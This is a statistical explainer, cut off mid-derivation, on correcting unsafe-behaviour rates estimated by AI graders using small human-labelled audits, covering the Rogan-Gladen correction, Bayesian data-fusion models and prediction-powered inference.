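# Correcting rate estimates from AI graders with a small human-labelled audit sample

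## Why counting an AI grader's flags gives the wrong rate

An AI grader, also called an LLM judge or autograder, is a language model that labels the outputs of another AI system, here usually as safe or unsafe. A grader can label millions of outputs that nobody has time to read, and evaluators mostly use it to estimate the rate of some behaviour, such as the share of conversations in which a model lies to its user. Because graders make mistakes, the share of outputs they flag generally differs from the share that really shows the behaviour. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use positive medical tests to estimate how many people are ill, and they have had a correction for it since 1978.

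The correction requires an audit sample, which is a small set of outputs labelled by both people and the grader. Many AI evaluations skip this correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, says it is common to report a grader's output without a correction or a confidence interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) calls statistics on raw grader scores part of "the status quo in the wild west of AI evaluation".

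### From the true rate to the raw rate

Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts of conversations with a model, and 1,000 of them (1%) are unsafe. The developer does not know this true rate, which epidemiologists call prevalence, and runs a grader on all the transcripts to find it. The grader flags 85% of the unsafe transcripts (its sensitivity) and 1% of the safe ones (its false-positive rate). Medical papers usually give specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate, or 99% here.

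| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 850 | 990 | 1,840 |
| Grader passes | 150 | 98,010 | 98,160 |
| All | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The developer sees only the right-hand column. The grader flags 1.84% of transcripts. This raw rate is nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the flags are false.

The same bookkeeping works for any population. A flag comes either from an unsafe output that the grader catches or from a safe output that it flags by mistake, so

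raw rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Write p for the raw rate, θ for the true rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. Then p = sθ + f(1 − θ), and collecting the terms in θ gives

p = f + (s − f)θ.

The flag rate is a linear function of the true rate. It starts at f, because a grader with a 1% false-positive rate flags about 1% of outputs even from a model that never misbehaves. The slope, s − f, is known as Youden's J (Youden, 1950, *Index for rating diagnostic tests*). J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe outputs equally often. In the example, J is 0.85 − 0.01 = 0.84.

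Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper from Meta, that the grader shrinks every true difference between two models by the factor J, the slope. If the developer halved the unsafe rate from 1% to 0.5%, the raw rate would fall from 1.84% to 1.42%, a drop of less than a quarter.

### Inverting the line

If the developer knows s and f, getting back to the true rate is school algebra. Subtract f from both sides and divide by the slope:

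θ = (p − f) / (s − f) = (p − f) / J.

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978), which calls the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate of prevalence". In the example, the correction gives (0.0184 − 0.01) / 0.84 = 0.0084 / 0.84 = 0.01, the 1% rate that the developer wanted to measure.

In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the estimator to a real survey. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw rate. This estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, partly because the specificity was estimated from only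 32 people known to be uninfected.

When J is zero, the formula divides by zero. No correction is possible in that case, because the grader flags the same share of outputs whatever the true rate is. A J just above zero is nearly as bad, because dividing by it magnifies small errors in p and f. The formula can also return an impossible answer. If the developer's estimate of f is 2% and the raw rate is 1.84%, the corrected rate is negative. Edwards and colleagues explain that such a result means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed raw rate, either because they are wrong or because they do not apply to the population under study.

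### Why false positives dominate when the behaviour is rare

Dividing the error in the raw rate by the true rate gives its relative size:

(p − θ) / θ = f/θ − (1 − J).

For the running example this is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, so the raw rate is 84% too high. Missed cases can at worst lower the raw rate to zero. False positives add f/θ, which has no upper limit, because the safe outputs that can produce them vastly outnumber the unsafe ones. With the same grader and a true rate of 0.1%, the raw rate would be 1.08%, almost eleven times the true rate.

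A very good grader does not escape this. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work through the case of a labeller at Pinterest with 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of only 0.1%. If 0.1% of content really violates a policy, the measured rate is still about 90% too high. Better sensitivity is no remedy either. Raise it from 85% to 95% in the running example and the raw rate moves further from the truth, to 1.94%, since the grader now catches more real cases and false flags no longer have as many misses to offset them. (The corrected rate does benefit, because J rises to 0.94.)

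The bias reverses for common behaviours. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that any imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. False flags and misses cancel when the true rate is θ = f / (1 − J), which is 6.25% in the running example. If 20% of the transcripts were unsafe, the grader would flag 17.8%.

*Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, from the job site Indeed, describes a language model that put 56.4% of about 4,000 records in the category of interest. People checked about 100 of the records and found that the model had a sensitivity of 73.5% and a specificity of 77.8%. Correcting for these error rates raised the estimate to 66.6%, with a 95% interval from 47.9% to 85.3%.

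Low sensitivity can hide a problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that checked AI agents handling customers' transactions. The grader caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found, and in one part of the data it flagged nothing. A raw rate of zero from such a grader puts no useful upper limit on the true rate, and no formula can provide one without human labels.

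False positives deserve most of the attention when unsafe behaviour is rare, but only if the grader catches a fair share of the real cases.

### What the audit sample measures

The developer doesn't know s and f, but can estimate them by having people label a random sample of the 100,000 transcripts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual setup, with a large set labelled only by the grader and a small set labelled by both the grader and people. The large set gives a precise estimate of how often the grader flags transcripts, which is not the true rate the developer wants. The human labels in the small set can be used to estimate that rate directly, but the estimate is very noisy.

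Each audited transcript falls into one of the four inner cells of the table above. A random audit of 1,000 should contain about ten unsafe transcripts, of which the grader flags eight or nine, and about 990 safe ones, of which it flags about ten. The share of unsafe transcripts that the grader flags is an estimate of its sensitivity, and the share of safe transcripts that it flags is an estimate of its false-positive rate. With only about ten unsafe transcripts, the sensitivity estimate is imprecise, and the uncertainty in both estimates carries over into the corrected rate.

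This procedure takes the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or that some rule settles their disagreements. A data-fusion model drops this assumption and treats human and machine labels as two imperfect readings of a hidden true state. Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026) built one for photographs of deer in *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data*.

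### Why agreement with people is not enough

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that researchers usually check graders against people with a correlation or agreement score, which cannot separate random noise from systematic bias. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI models for undesirable behaviour, is a typical case. Its grader matched human annotators in 86.7% of 180 comparisons, about as often as the annotators matched each other. That is decent evidence that the grader applies the rubric sensibly, but it does not show whether counting the grader's flags overstates or understates the true rate, or by how much.

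High agreement with the true labels doesn't guarantee an accurate rate, because agreement depends on the sum of misses and false flags, while the error in the rate depends on their difference. In the running example, the grader makes 150 misses and 990 false flags, so it is wrong on 1,140 transcripts and agrees with the true labels on 98.86%. Its raw count is too high by 990 − 150 = 840. The same 1,140 mistakes could produce very different rates. With 570 of each kind, the raw rate would equal the true rate of 1%. If all 1,140 were false flags, the raw rate would be 2.14%. If the grader missed all 1,000 unsafe transcripts and wrongly flagged 140 safe ones, it would be 0.14%. A grader that never flagged anything would have 99% agreement, slightly higher than the grader in the running example.

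Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, so a grader that never flags anything gets a kappa of zero. But kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is. The grader in the running example has a kappa of about 0.59 on the developer's transcripts. On a test set that was half unsafe, the same grader would score 0.84, even though its plain agreement would drop to 92%. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), human raters agreed on 99.0% of their labels in one category but had an average kappa of only 0.17, because one label made up 99.3% of the total.

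Collot and colleagues recommend J instead, or balanced accuracy, which is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They compare two safety graders on 1,000 labelled outputs, 8.3% of which are violations. The first has 85% accuracy and a J of 0.61, and the second has 90% accuracy and a J of 0.49. The second is more accurate but shrinks measured differences between models more. However, a grader with a higher J can still give a worse uncorrected rate. The counts imply that the first grader flags 19.6% of the outputs and the second flags 11.6%, which is closer to the true 8.3%. J measures how well a grader separates safe outputs from unsafe ones, but correcting its flag rate still requires both s and f.

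### Expressing the uncertainty

The Rogan-Gladen formula treats s and f as known numbers. A Bayesian model treats s, f and the true rate as unknown, and describes what is known about each with a probability distribution. The distribution before the data come in is called the prior. The model then gives more weight to values that would make the observed counts likely, which produces the posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

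Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed an antibody survey from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Of 3,330 residents tested in Santa Clara County, California, 50 were positive, or 1.5%. After adjusting for who had taken part, the survey's researchers reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected. In earlier trials, the test had been negative for 399 of 401 people without antibodies and positive for 103 of 122 people with them. Gelman and Carpenter combined the survey and trial counts, using flat priors, which favour no value over another. Their 95% credible interval for the infection rate ran from 0% to 1.8%. The test's false-positive rate was probably around 0.5%, but 401 people are too few to exclude a rate near 1.5%, at which all 50 positives could have been false. The model also keeps the estimated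 infection rate between 0 and 1, so it cannot be negative.

The reliability of a credible interval depends on its model and prior, so statisticians also consider coverage, which is how often a method's intervals contain the true value over repeated use. A method's 95% intervals should contain it 95% of the time, and simulations with a known true value can test this.

Suppose the developer audits several models with the same grader. Complete pooling assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity on every model, which ignores real differences. With no pooling, each sensitivity is estimated separately from only a handful of unsafe transcripts. Partial pooling is a compromise that uses a hierarchical statistical model. It treats the sensitivities as draws from a common distribution, estimates how widely they vary, and pulls the estimates based on little data towards the average.

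Partial pooling can depend heavily on the prior when there are few groups to learn from. Gelman and Carpenter applied it to a later version of the Santa Clara data, which had 13 studies of specificity but only three of sensitivity. Three studies were too few to show how much sensitivity varies, and with a weak prior on that variation, the interval for the infection rate ran from 0% to 16%. A tighter prior, which they justified by what was plausible for such tests, narrowed it to 0.1% to 2.1%.

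All these methods assume that the grader's error rates in the audit also hold for the outputs being corrected. Suppose the developer takes the 1% false-positive rate from one model's audit and applies it to a second model, whose safe answers the grader wrongly flags 2% of the time. If the second model's true rate is also 1%, the corrected figure will be about 2.2%. Which grader errors can a small audit correct, and which remain in the reported rate?

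## How a Bayesian data-fusion model combines human and machine labels

A Bayesian data-fusion model describes how each label arises. For any candidate values of the true rate and the error rates, it gives the probability of every human and machine label. The product of these probabilities is the joint likelihood, which is higher for values that explain the labels better. The simplest version has three unknowns, θ, s and f, and assumes the human labels are correct. The model Cohen and colleagues built for deer photographs adds human error, a five-point scale, machine confidence and explanatory variables.

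### The binary model

Suppose the developer audits 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and has only the grader's labels for the other 99,000. Each transcript falls into one of six cells.

| Cell | Probability | Example count |
|---|---|---|
| Audited: unsafe, flagged | θs | a = 8 |
| Audited: unsafe, passed | θ(1 − s) | b = 2 |
| Audited: safe, flagged | (1 − θ)f | c = 10 |
| Audited: safe, passed | (1 − θ)(1 − f) | d = 980 |
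| Grader only: flagged | p = f + (s − f)θ | m = 1,822 |
| Grader only: passed | 1 − p | k = 97,178 |

Raising each probability to the power of its count and multiplying gives the joint likelihood:

L(θ, s, f) ∝ (θs)^a × (θ(1 − s))^b × ((1 − θ)f)^c × ((1 − θ)(1 − f))^d × p^m × (1 − p)^k.

Chen and colleagues and Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), the latter in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use this likelihood for AI graders. Both teams look for the single set of values that maximises it. A Bayesian analysis instead multiplies it by a prior for each unknown, usually a Beta distribution. The density of Beta(α, β) at x is proportional to x^(α − 1)(1 − x)^(β − 1). Audit counts add to α and β, so 8 hits and 2 misses turn a flat prior on sensitivity, Beta(1, 1), into Beta(9, 3). A developer whose earlier audit of the same grader found 85 hits and 15 misses could start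 from Beta(86, 16).

In the audit part of the likelihood, the three unknowns separate:

θ^(a + b) (1 − θ)^(c + d) × s^a (1 − s)^b × f^c (1 − f)^d.

In the audit, therefore, only the ten unsafe transcripts provide information about s, only the 990 safe ones provide information about f, and the number of each provides information about θ. With flat priors, the audit alone gives 95% credible intervals of 48% to 94% for s and about 0.6% to 1.8% for both f and θ.

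The grader-only labels provide information only about the flag rate p. A true rate of 1% with s = 85% and f = 1% gives p = 1.84%, but so does a true rate of zero with f = 1.84%. Another million grader labels would not distinguish these cases. Chen and colleagues derive the Fisher information for each dataset, a matrix that measures how sharply the likelihood responds to changes in the unknowns. The audit's matrix is diagonal, so the audit provides separate information about each unknown. The matrix for the grader-only labels has rank one, so these labels can determine only one combination of the three unknowns.

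Together, the two datasets limit which combinations of the unknowns are plausible. If p is close to 1.84%, a false-positive rate of 0.6% and a sensitivity of 80% imply a true rate of about 1.56%. With the same sensitivity but a false-positive rate of 1.5%, the implied true rate falls to 0.43%. The posterior distribution weights such combinations by how well they also fit the audit.

For this simple model, the best-fitting true rate has a closed form. In the audit, 8 of the 18 flagged transcripts and 2 of the 982 passed ones are unsafe. Applying these shares to all 1,840 flagged and 98,160 passed transcripts gives 818 + 200 = 1,018 unsafe transcripts, or 1.02%. The grader's flags split the transcripts into a small group where unsafe ones are common and a large group where they are rare, and the audit estimates the rate in each.

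### Computing with hidden labels

Richer models have no such shortcut, so statisticians fit them by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that draw thousands of random samples from the posterior. One of these, Gibbs sampling, shows what it means to treat the true state as hidden. In the binary model, it alternates between two steps.

1. Given current values of θ, s and f, fill in the missing truth. At θ = 1%, s = 85% and f = 1%, a flagged transcript is unsafe with probability θs/p = 0.0085/0.0184, or 46%. A passed transcript is unsafe with probability 0.15%. The algorithm therefore marks about 842 of the 1,822 flagged transcripts as unsafe, and about 149 of the 97,178 passed ones, with random variation around both numbers.
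2. Given these provisional labels, draw new values of θ, s and f from their Beta distributions, as if people had labelled everything. Then return to the first step.

The sampled values of θ approximate its posterior distribution. Their spread includes the uncertainty about which transcripts are unsafe, because the provisional labels change in every cycle.

When the audit contains few unsafe transcripts, s can take implausible values. Shen and colleagues therefore confine s and f to 75% credible intervals computed from the audit, which makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias. These intervals add no new information about the grader, because the likelihood already includes the same audit data. An informative prior from an earlier audit does add information, provided the grader has not changed. Shen and colleagues also describe a version that groups the outputs by the grader's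 confidence and estimates θ, s and f separately in each group.

### Allowing for human error

At low true rates, even careful reviewers can distort the estimate. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.5% of safe transcripts as unsafe, an audit of 1,000 transcripts that includes ten unsafe ones will also produce about five false cases. A data-fusion model can estimate the reviewers' sensitivity and false-positive rate too, but this raises the number of unknowns from three to five. The four audit cells give only three independent proportions, and the grader-only labels just make one of them, the flag rate, more precise. The missing information has to come from priors or from further labels on the same outputs.

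*Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (Wang, Lauha and Dunson, 2024) models the errors of 46 Finnish birdwatchers who identified species in 3,997 sound clips, with 97% of the possible labels missing. Each birdwatcher has a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate, with informative priors. A fuller version lets these rates differ between species and partially pools them, so the estimates for someone who labelled few clips of a rare bird also use their record on other birds and the records of other birdwatchers. The same structure would suit a team of safety reviewers with different specialities.

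### The deer model, layer by layer

Cohen and colleagues studied how habitat affects the health of white-tailed deer in North Carolina. Motion-triggered cameras had taken 104,464 photographs of solitary deer, in 17,471 sequences. An AI model scored all of them in about 40 minutes, a task that would have taken people more than five months. The analysis used 92 human scores.

The hidden state is the animal's body condition, Y, a whole number from 1 (extremely thin) to 5 (plump). Three further layers connect Y to the human scores, the AI's output and the habitat.

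The human layer is an ordered probit. It imagines that an annotator forms an impression on a continuous scale, with random variation that follows a normal curve, and then reports the category into which the impression falls. If the true score is y, annotator j reports z with probability

Φ(κ(y, z) − ν(y, j)) − Φ(κ(y, z − 1) − ν(y, j)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ν(y, j) is the annotator's average impression of such a deer, and the κ are the cutoffs between categories. Since both depend on y, the formula amounts to a table of error rates with one row for each true score. The model partially pools the annotators by drawing their averages from a common distribution with a small variance, 0.2.

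For each photograph, the AI model produces five confidences that add up to one, such as (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0). The AI layer treats this vector as data with a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta distribution to several shares of a total. The distribution's mean, α(y), depends on the true score y. Its precision, exp(ω₀ + ω·U), determines how tightly the confidences cluster around that mean and can depend on measures of image quality U, such as lighting. In this layer, a bad photograph can make the AI's output more variable, but it cannot shift the average output towards thinner or fatter scores.

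The ecological layer is another ordered probit, this time for the true score itself:

P(Y = y) = Φ(τ(y) − η) − Φ(τ(y − 1) − η), with η = β₀ + β·X.

Here τ is another set of cutoffs, and X contains six explanatory variables: whether the animal is a buck in the autumn rut, local deer abundance, human population density, landscape diversity, and two measures of green vegetation (open and forested). Cohen and colleagues wanted to estimate the coefficients β.

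The posterior distribution is proportional to the product of these layers and the priors:

P(human scores | Y) × P(AI confidences | Y) × P(Y | habitat) × priors.

The priors on β are normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. For a deer with true score y, the AI's expected confidence under the prior is 0.4 on y and 0.15 on each other score. Cohen and colleagues justify this weak preference for the right answer by earlier validation of the AI. The prior for the human cutoffs centres on annotators who are right 95% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other four scores. The data can change the 95% figure only slightly, because there are only 92 human scores and no two people scored the same photograph.

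To fit the model, Cohen and colleagues draw each deer's true score by Gibbs sampling, much as in the binary case. The probability of each candidate score is proportional to the product of its habitat, human and AI terms. They update the other parameters with an adaptive Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which proposes small changes and accepts them more readily when they raise the posterior probability. They ran 15,000 iterations and discarded the first 10,000. The Dirichlet density breaks down when a confidence is exactly zero or one, so they added 0.001 to every element of any vector containing such a value and rescaled it to sum to one. Graders that report confidences of exactly zero or one would need a similar adjustment.

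### What confidences and repeated images contribute

Ecologists commonly keep only the AI predictions above some confidence threshold and treat those as correct. With the 90% threshold that experts recommended, Cohen and colleagues would have lost 30% of the deer sequences. The threshold would also exclude the example vector above, whose top confidence is 0.7. The remaining cases are also easier for the AI to classify, so they may not be typical of the population.

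A lower threshold keeps more cases but ignores how much the confidences differ in reliability. An AI's confidence of 0.7 need not mean that it is right 70% of the time. The fusion model estimates what such a value is worth from how confidences vary with the true score. Suppose the AI on average puts 0.6 on the correct score and 0.1 on each other score, the values that Cohen and colleagues used in their simulation. The Dirichlet formula then simplifies, and a photograph favours a true score of 3 over 4 by a factor of

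(c₃ / c₄)^(precision / 2),

where c₃ and c₄ are the confidences in the two scores. For the example vector, c₃/c₄ is 3.5. At a precision of 1, the photograph favours score 3 by a factor of only 1.9. At a precision of 4, the same confidences favour it by a factor of 12. An uncertain photograph still counts, with a weight that reflects its quality.

For repeated photographs of one animal, the model multiplies these factors. Five photographs with the example vector and a precision of 1 would favour score 3 by about 23 to 1. The multiplication is valid only if the AI's errors on the five photographs are independent once the true score is known. The cameras took bursts at intervals of about a second, so an awkward pose or poor light may well affect several frames in the same way, and 23 to 1 would then overstate the evidence for score 3. Repeated photographs also show how much the AI's output varies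 when the true score stays the same.

For language models, independence fails badly. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times for each answer. If repeated judgments of one item have correlation ρ, then N of them are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

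independent ones. On the half of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so that ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. However many times the grader runs, the total cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is at most two here.

Zhang and Martinez also fitted a model that wrongly treated repeated judgments of the same item as independent. Its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate missed the human-labelled value in all 42 of their settings. They fixed this with a beta-binomial distribution, which gives each item its own probability of a positive judgment, so that repeated judgments of an item are correlated. The change adds one parameter, ρ, and raised coverage to 90% on the balanced data. Anyone who adapts the deer model to repeated grader calls should include a similar correlation.

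### The assumptions

The most important assumption is that the AI's output depends on habitat only through the true score, or P(C | Y, X) = P(C | Y), where C is the confidence vector, Y is the true score and X is habitat. Apart from differences in precision, two deer in equally good condition must produce the same distribution of confidences in an open field and in a forest. If the AI rates deer as plumper in bright fields than they are, that error will appear in the model's results as a health benefit of open habitat. Letting α depend on habitat would relax the assumption, but estimating the differences would require enough human scores in each habitat, and 92 scores are far too few.

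The model also relies on several other assumptions:

- Human and AI errors are independent given the true score. If a thick winter coat misleads both, the model takes their agreement as strong evidence for the wrong answer.
- Annotators make the same kinds of error in every habitat, and each of their errors is independent of the others.
- Each sequence shows a single animal with one fixed condition. Cohen and colleagues left out groups because nobody could track individuals from frame to frame, and they warn that this may bias the results if group size is related to health.
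- Sequences are independent once the explanatory variables are known, although one camera often contributes several sequences and may photograph the same deer more than once.
- The choice of photographs for human scoring carries no information about the animals' condition beyond what the model already includes.

### From deer to unsafe outputs

Each layer of the deer model has a counterpart in the evaluation of AI behaviour.

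| Part of the model | Deer study | Unsafe AI behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Body condition, 1 to 5 | Severity of the behaviour in one transcript |
| Human labels | Scores from trained annotators | Ratings from reviewers of varying strictness |
| Machine labels | Confidences over five scores | Grader's scores over severity levels |
| Influences on precision | Image quality | Transcript length, language or missing context |
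| Influences on the true state | Season, sex and habitat | Model, prompt type and setting |
| Repeated readings | Photographs of one animal | Several grader calls on one transcript |

Some answers to a prompt may be safe and others unsafe, so ten answers to the same prompt do not share one hidden state the way photos in a sequence do. Ten grader calls on a single answer do, but they all use identical text, so they add less information than new photographs of a deer would. Errors may be less correlated across different graders, or across grader prompts that ask about the behaviour in different ways.

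The prior on human accuracy would also need to change. An accuracy of 95% is reasonable for a five-point scale on which several scores are common. But if a behaviour occurs in 1% of transcripts, reviewers with that accuracy would wrongly flag about 50 of the 990 safe transcripts in an audit of 1,000, five times the number of real cases. A developer would need good evidence about the reviewers' false-positive rate, for instance from having several people label the same transcripts.

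A larger difference is that the two studies estimate different quantities. Cohen and colleagues wanted regression effects, such as the effect of open habitat on body condition, and their simulation tested estimates of those effects and of individual animals' scores. The developer wants one overall rate. A mistake about the error rates can barely change a regression effect but make an overall rate badly wrong. Suppose two models have true rates of 1% and 0.5%, and the grader flags them at 1.84% and 1.42%. If the developer believes that the grader's false-positive rate, f, is 2% when it is really 1%, the corrected difference between the models is 0.51 percentage points, almost exactly right, but the corrected rate for the first model is −0.19%. The difference is this accurate only if the grader has the same error rates on both models. Recovering habitat effects is therefore weak evidence that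 the approach would recover a small overall rate.

The fusion model can still produce a rate. Each posterior draw assigns a severity to every transcript, and the share of transcripts at or above a chosen severity is one draw of the rate in that dataset. For a different mix of prompts, the developer would predict the rate for each prompt type and average these rates in proportion to the new mix. Cohen and colleagues do something close to the prediction step when they predict the probability of a high body score at 1,264 locations across the state.

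### Related designs

Continuous-score occupancy models also avoid thresholds. Tessa Rhinehart and colleagues published one for sound recordings in 2022, and *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates* (Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues, 2025) applies it to howler monkeys in Belize. The model has two levels of hidden state, which are whether the species is present at a site and whether a recording contains its call. Classifier scores follow one normal distribution for recordings with the call and another for those without, so every score from an unoccupied site comes from the second distribution. The main output is the share of occupied sites, not the share of recordings with a call. The AI counterpart would be the share of prompts or users for which a model ever misbehaves. False positives are especially harmful to estimates of site occupancy, because one false flag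 among thousands of recordings can make an empty site look occupied.

Barry, one of the statisticians involved, explains in *Avoiding Confusion* how Spence and colleagues (2025) model counts, using the example of an AI system that sorts images of plankton. On test images with known answers, the system recognised 909 of 955 copepods, a kind of small crustacean, and mistook 71 of 4,122 pieces of detritus for copepods. A Bayesian model combines these test results with the AI's counts from a survey to estimate how many organisms of each kind to expect. It can use a Poisson distribution when the organisms are scattered at random or a negative binomial when they cluster. A company faces a similar problem when it wants to estimate the expected number of unsafe incidents per day and the incidents occasionally come in bursts.

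Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, stay closest to the overall rate. Their method, Precise Quantifier, divides classifier scores into bins and uses labelled examples to estimate the share of positives and of negatives that fall into each bin. In the unlabelled data, a score falls into bin i with probability

θ × (share of positives in bin i) + (1 − θ) × (share of negatives in bin i).

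With two bins, the share of positives that fall in the upper bin is s, and the share of negatives that do is f. Using more bins keeps more of the information in the scores, without requiring the scores to follow a normal or Dirichlet distribution. The labelled and unlabelled sets can have different true rates, so a developer could add unsafe examples to the labelled set to estimate sensitivity better. The key assumption is that the score distribution for positives is the same in both sets, and likewise for negatives. The added examples would violate this assumption if they were more blatant than the model's natural misbehaviour.

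*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for comparisons in which people and AI graders choose the better of two responses or declare a tie. The model uses no trusted labels. It gives each human rater a table of error rates, with a prior that favours correct answers, and each AI grader a bias towards the response in one position. Showing the pair in both orders reveals this bias. If A and B are the two responses, the grader's log-odds of preferring A are 2t + 2b in one order and 2t − 2b in the other, where t is the real preference and b the position bias. A quarter of the difference is b. A swap like this isolates one known bias without ground truth, but it cannot measure how often a grader wrongly flags safe behaviour.

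The UK AI Security Institute's regression for autograders, which Dubois and colleagues describe, has no hidden true state. It predicts each score with an ordered logistic regression, a close relative of the probit, from who gave the score and which model produced the answer:

φ = β₀ + grader effect + model effect + (grader × model) effect,

where φ is the average position on a continuous scale that cutoffs divide into scores. Human scores serve as the reference, and the regression can partially pool graders of the same type. In the paper's examples, which use simulated data, a grader effect shows that an AI grader is stricter than people, and an interaction can show that it favours answers from its own model family. The second of these is the kind of dependence that the deer model rules out. The regression can detect it when people and graders score outputs from the same models, but its estimates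 describe differences in scoring, and turning them into a true rate of unsafe behaviour requires a further assumption about how human scores relate to the truth.

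## How much precision the audit and the grader's labels give together

If the developer draws the audit at random from the outputs whose rate it wants to know, it can remove the grader's bias from the estimate, whatever kinds of mistake the grader makes. This works because the gap between the grader's rate and the human rate is, on average, the same in the audit as in the whole population. The developer can use any probability sample, meaning one that gives every output a known chance of selection above zero, as long as the analysis gives more weight to outputs with a smaller chance. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, points out that the investigator sets these chances, so the estimate stays valid even if the grader predicts human labels badly. Sampling error remains, and its size depends heavily on how the developer combines the labels and which outputs people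 read.

### One family of estimates

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts the grader's overcount in the audit from the raw rate. In the example audit, people found 10 unsafe transcripts among 1,000 and the grader flagged 18, an overcount of 0.8 percentage points. Subtracting this from the raw rate of 1.84% gives 1.04%.

The same estimate can start from the human labels instead. People found a rate of 1.00% in the audit, where the grader flagged 1.80% of transcripts, slightly fewer than the 1.84% it flagged elsewhere. The audit therefore seems to contain slightly too few suspicious transcripts, and PPI adds the difference of 0.04 points. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply this adjustment by a tuning parameter λ:

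estimate = human rate in audit + λ × (raw rate outside audit − raw rate in audit).

The estimate doesn't use the grader's labels when λ = 0, and it is the PPI estimate when λ = 1. The difference in brackets is zero on average, so any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate.

The Rogan-Gladen correction belongs to the same family, with λ = 1/J. If s and f are estimated from the audit, the raw rate within the audit is exactly f + J × the human rate. Substituting this into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the expression above. In the example audit, J is 0.79, so λ is 1.27 and the estimate is 1.05%.

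Survey statisticians knew these estimators long before AI graders existed. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that PPI for an average is the "difference estimator" of survey sampling, and that PPI++ is the generalised regression estimator, which dates from the 1970s.

### The variance of the Rogan-Gladen correction

The corrected rate is (p − f)/(s − f), and the developer has to estimate all three quantities. A small error in p changes the result by 1/J times that error. An error in f changes it by −(1 − θ)/J times the error, and an error in s by −θ/J times the error. Squaring these factors and multiplying them by the binomial variances gives

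variance ≈ (1/J²) × [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/n₁],

where N is the number of grader-only labels and the audit contains n₀ safe and n₁ unsafe transcripts. The factor 1/J² multiplies everything. For a grader with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, J is 0.2 and the factor is 25.

In the running example, with 990 safe and 10 unsafe transcripts in the audit, the three terms in the brackets are 0.18, 9.80 and 1.28 millionths. Dividing their sum by J² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.40 percentage points. Human labels alone have a standard error of √(θ(1 − θ)/n), which is 0.31 points for an audit of n = 1,000 transcripts, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the grader than by applying the Rogan-Gladen correction.

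Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, which the audit estimates from about ten false flags. More grader labels cannot help, because they shrink only the first term. If the developer knew s and f exactly, only that term would remain, and the standard error would fall to 0.05 points.

Lee and colleagues build confidence intervals from this variance, after adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to each of the two error-rate counts to stabilise them. They simulated a grader with error rates of 10% and 30%, using 200 audit labels and 1,000 grader-only labels. The intervals' coverage stayed close to 95% at every true rate they tried. But their simulated audits always contained 100 examples of each true label, whereas a random audit of 1,000 transcripts at a 1% rate contains about ten unsafe ones.

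They also propose choosing the mix of true labels in the audit. The developer labels a pilot sample of perhaps ten examples of each kind, and then aims for a ratio of safe to unsafe examples of about

(1/p − 1) × √(f / (1 − s)).

For the running example, the ratio is about 14 to 1, or 930 safe and 70 unsafe transcripts. Using this ratio would reduce the standard error only from 0.40 to 0.39, because the false-positive rate remains the main source of error. People also don't know which transcripts are unsafe before reading them. To find 70 by random sampling, they would have to label about 7,000 transcripts, and those labels alone would give a standard error of 0.12.

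### The best use of a random audit

With plentiful grader labels, the variance of an estimate in the PPI++ family is

[θ(1 − θ) − 2λJθ(1 − θ) + λ²p(1 − p)] / n.

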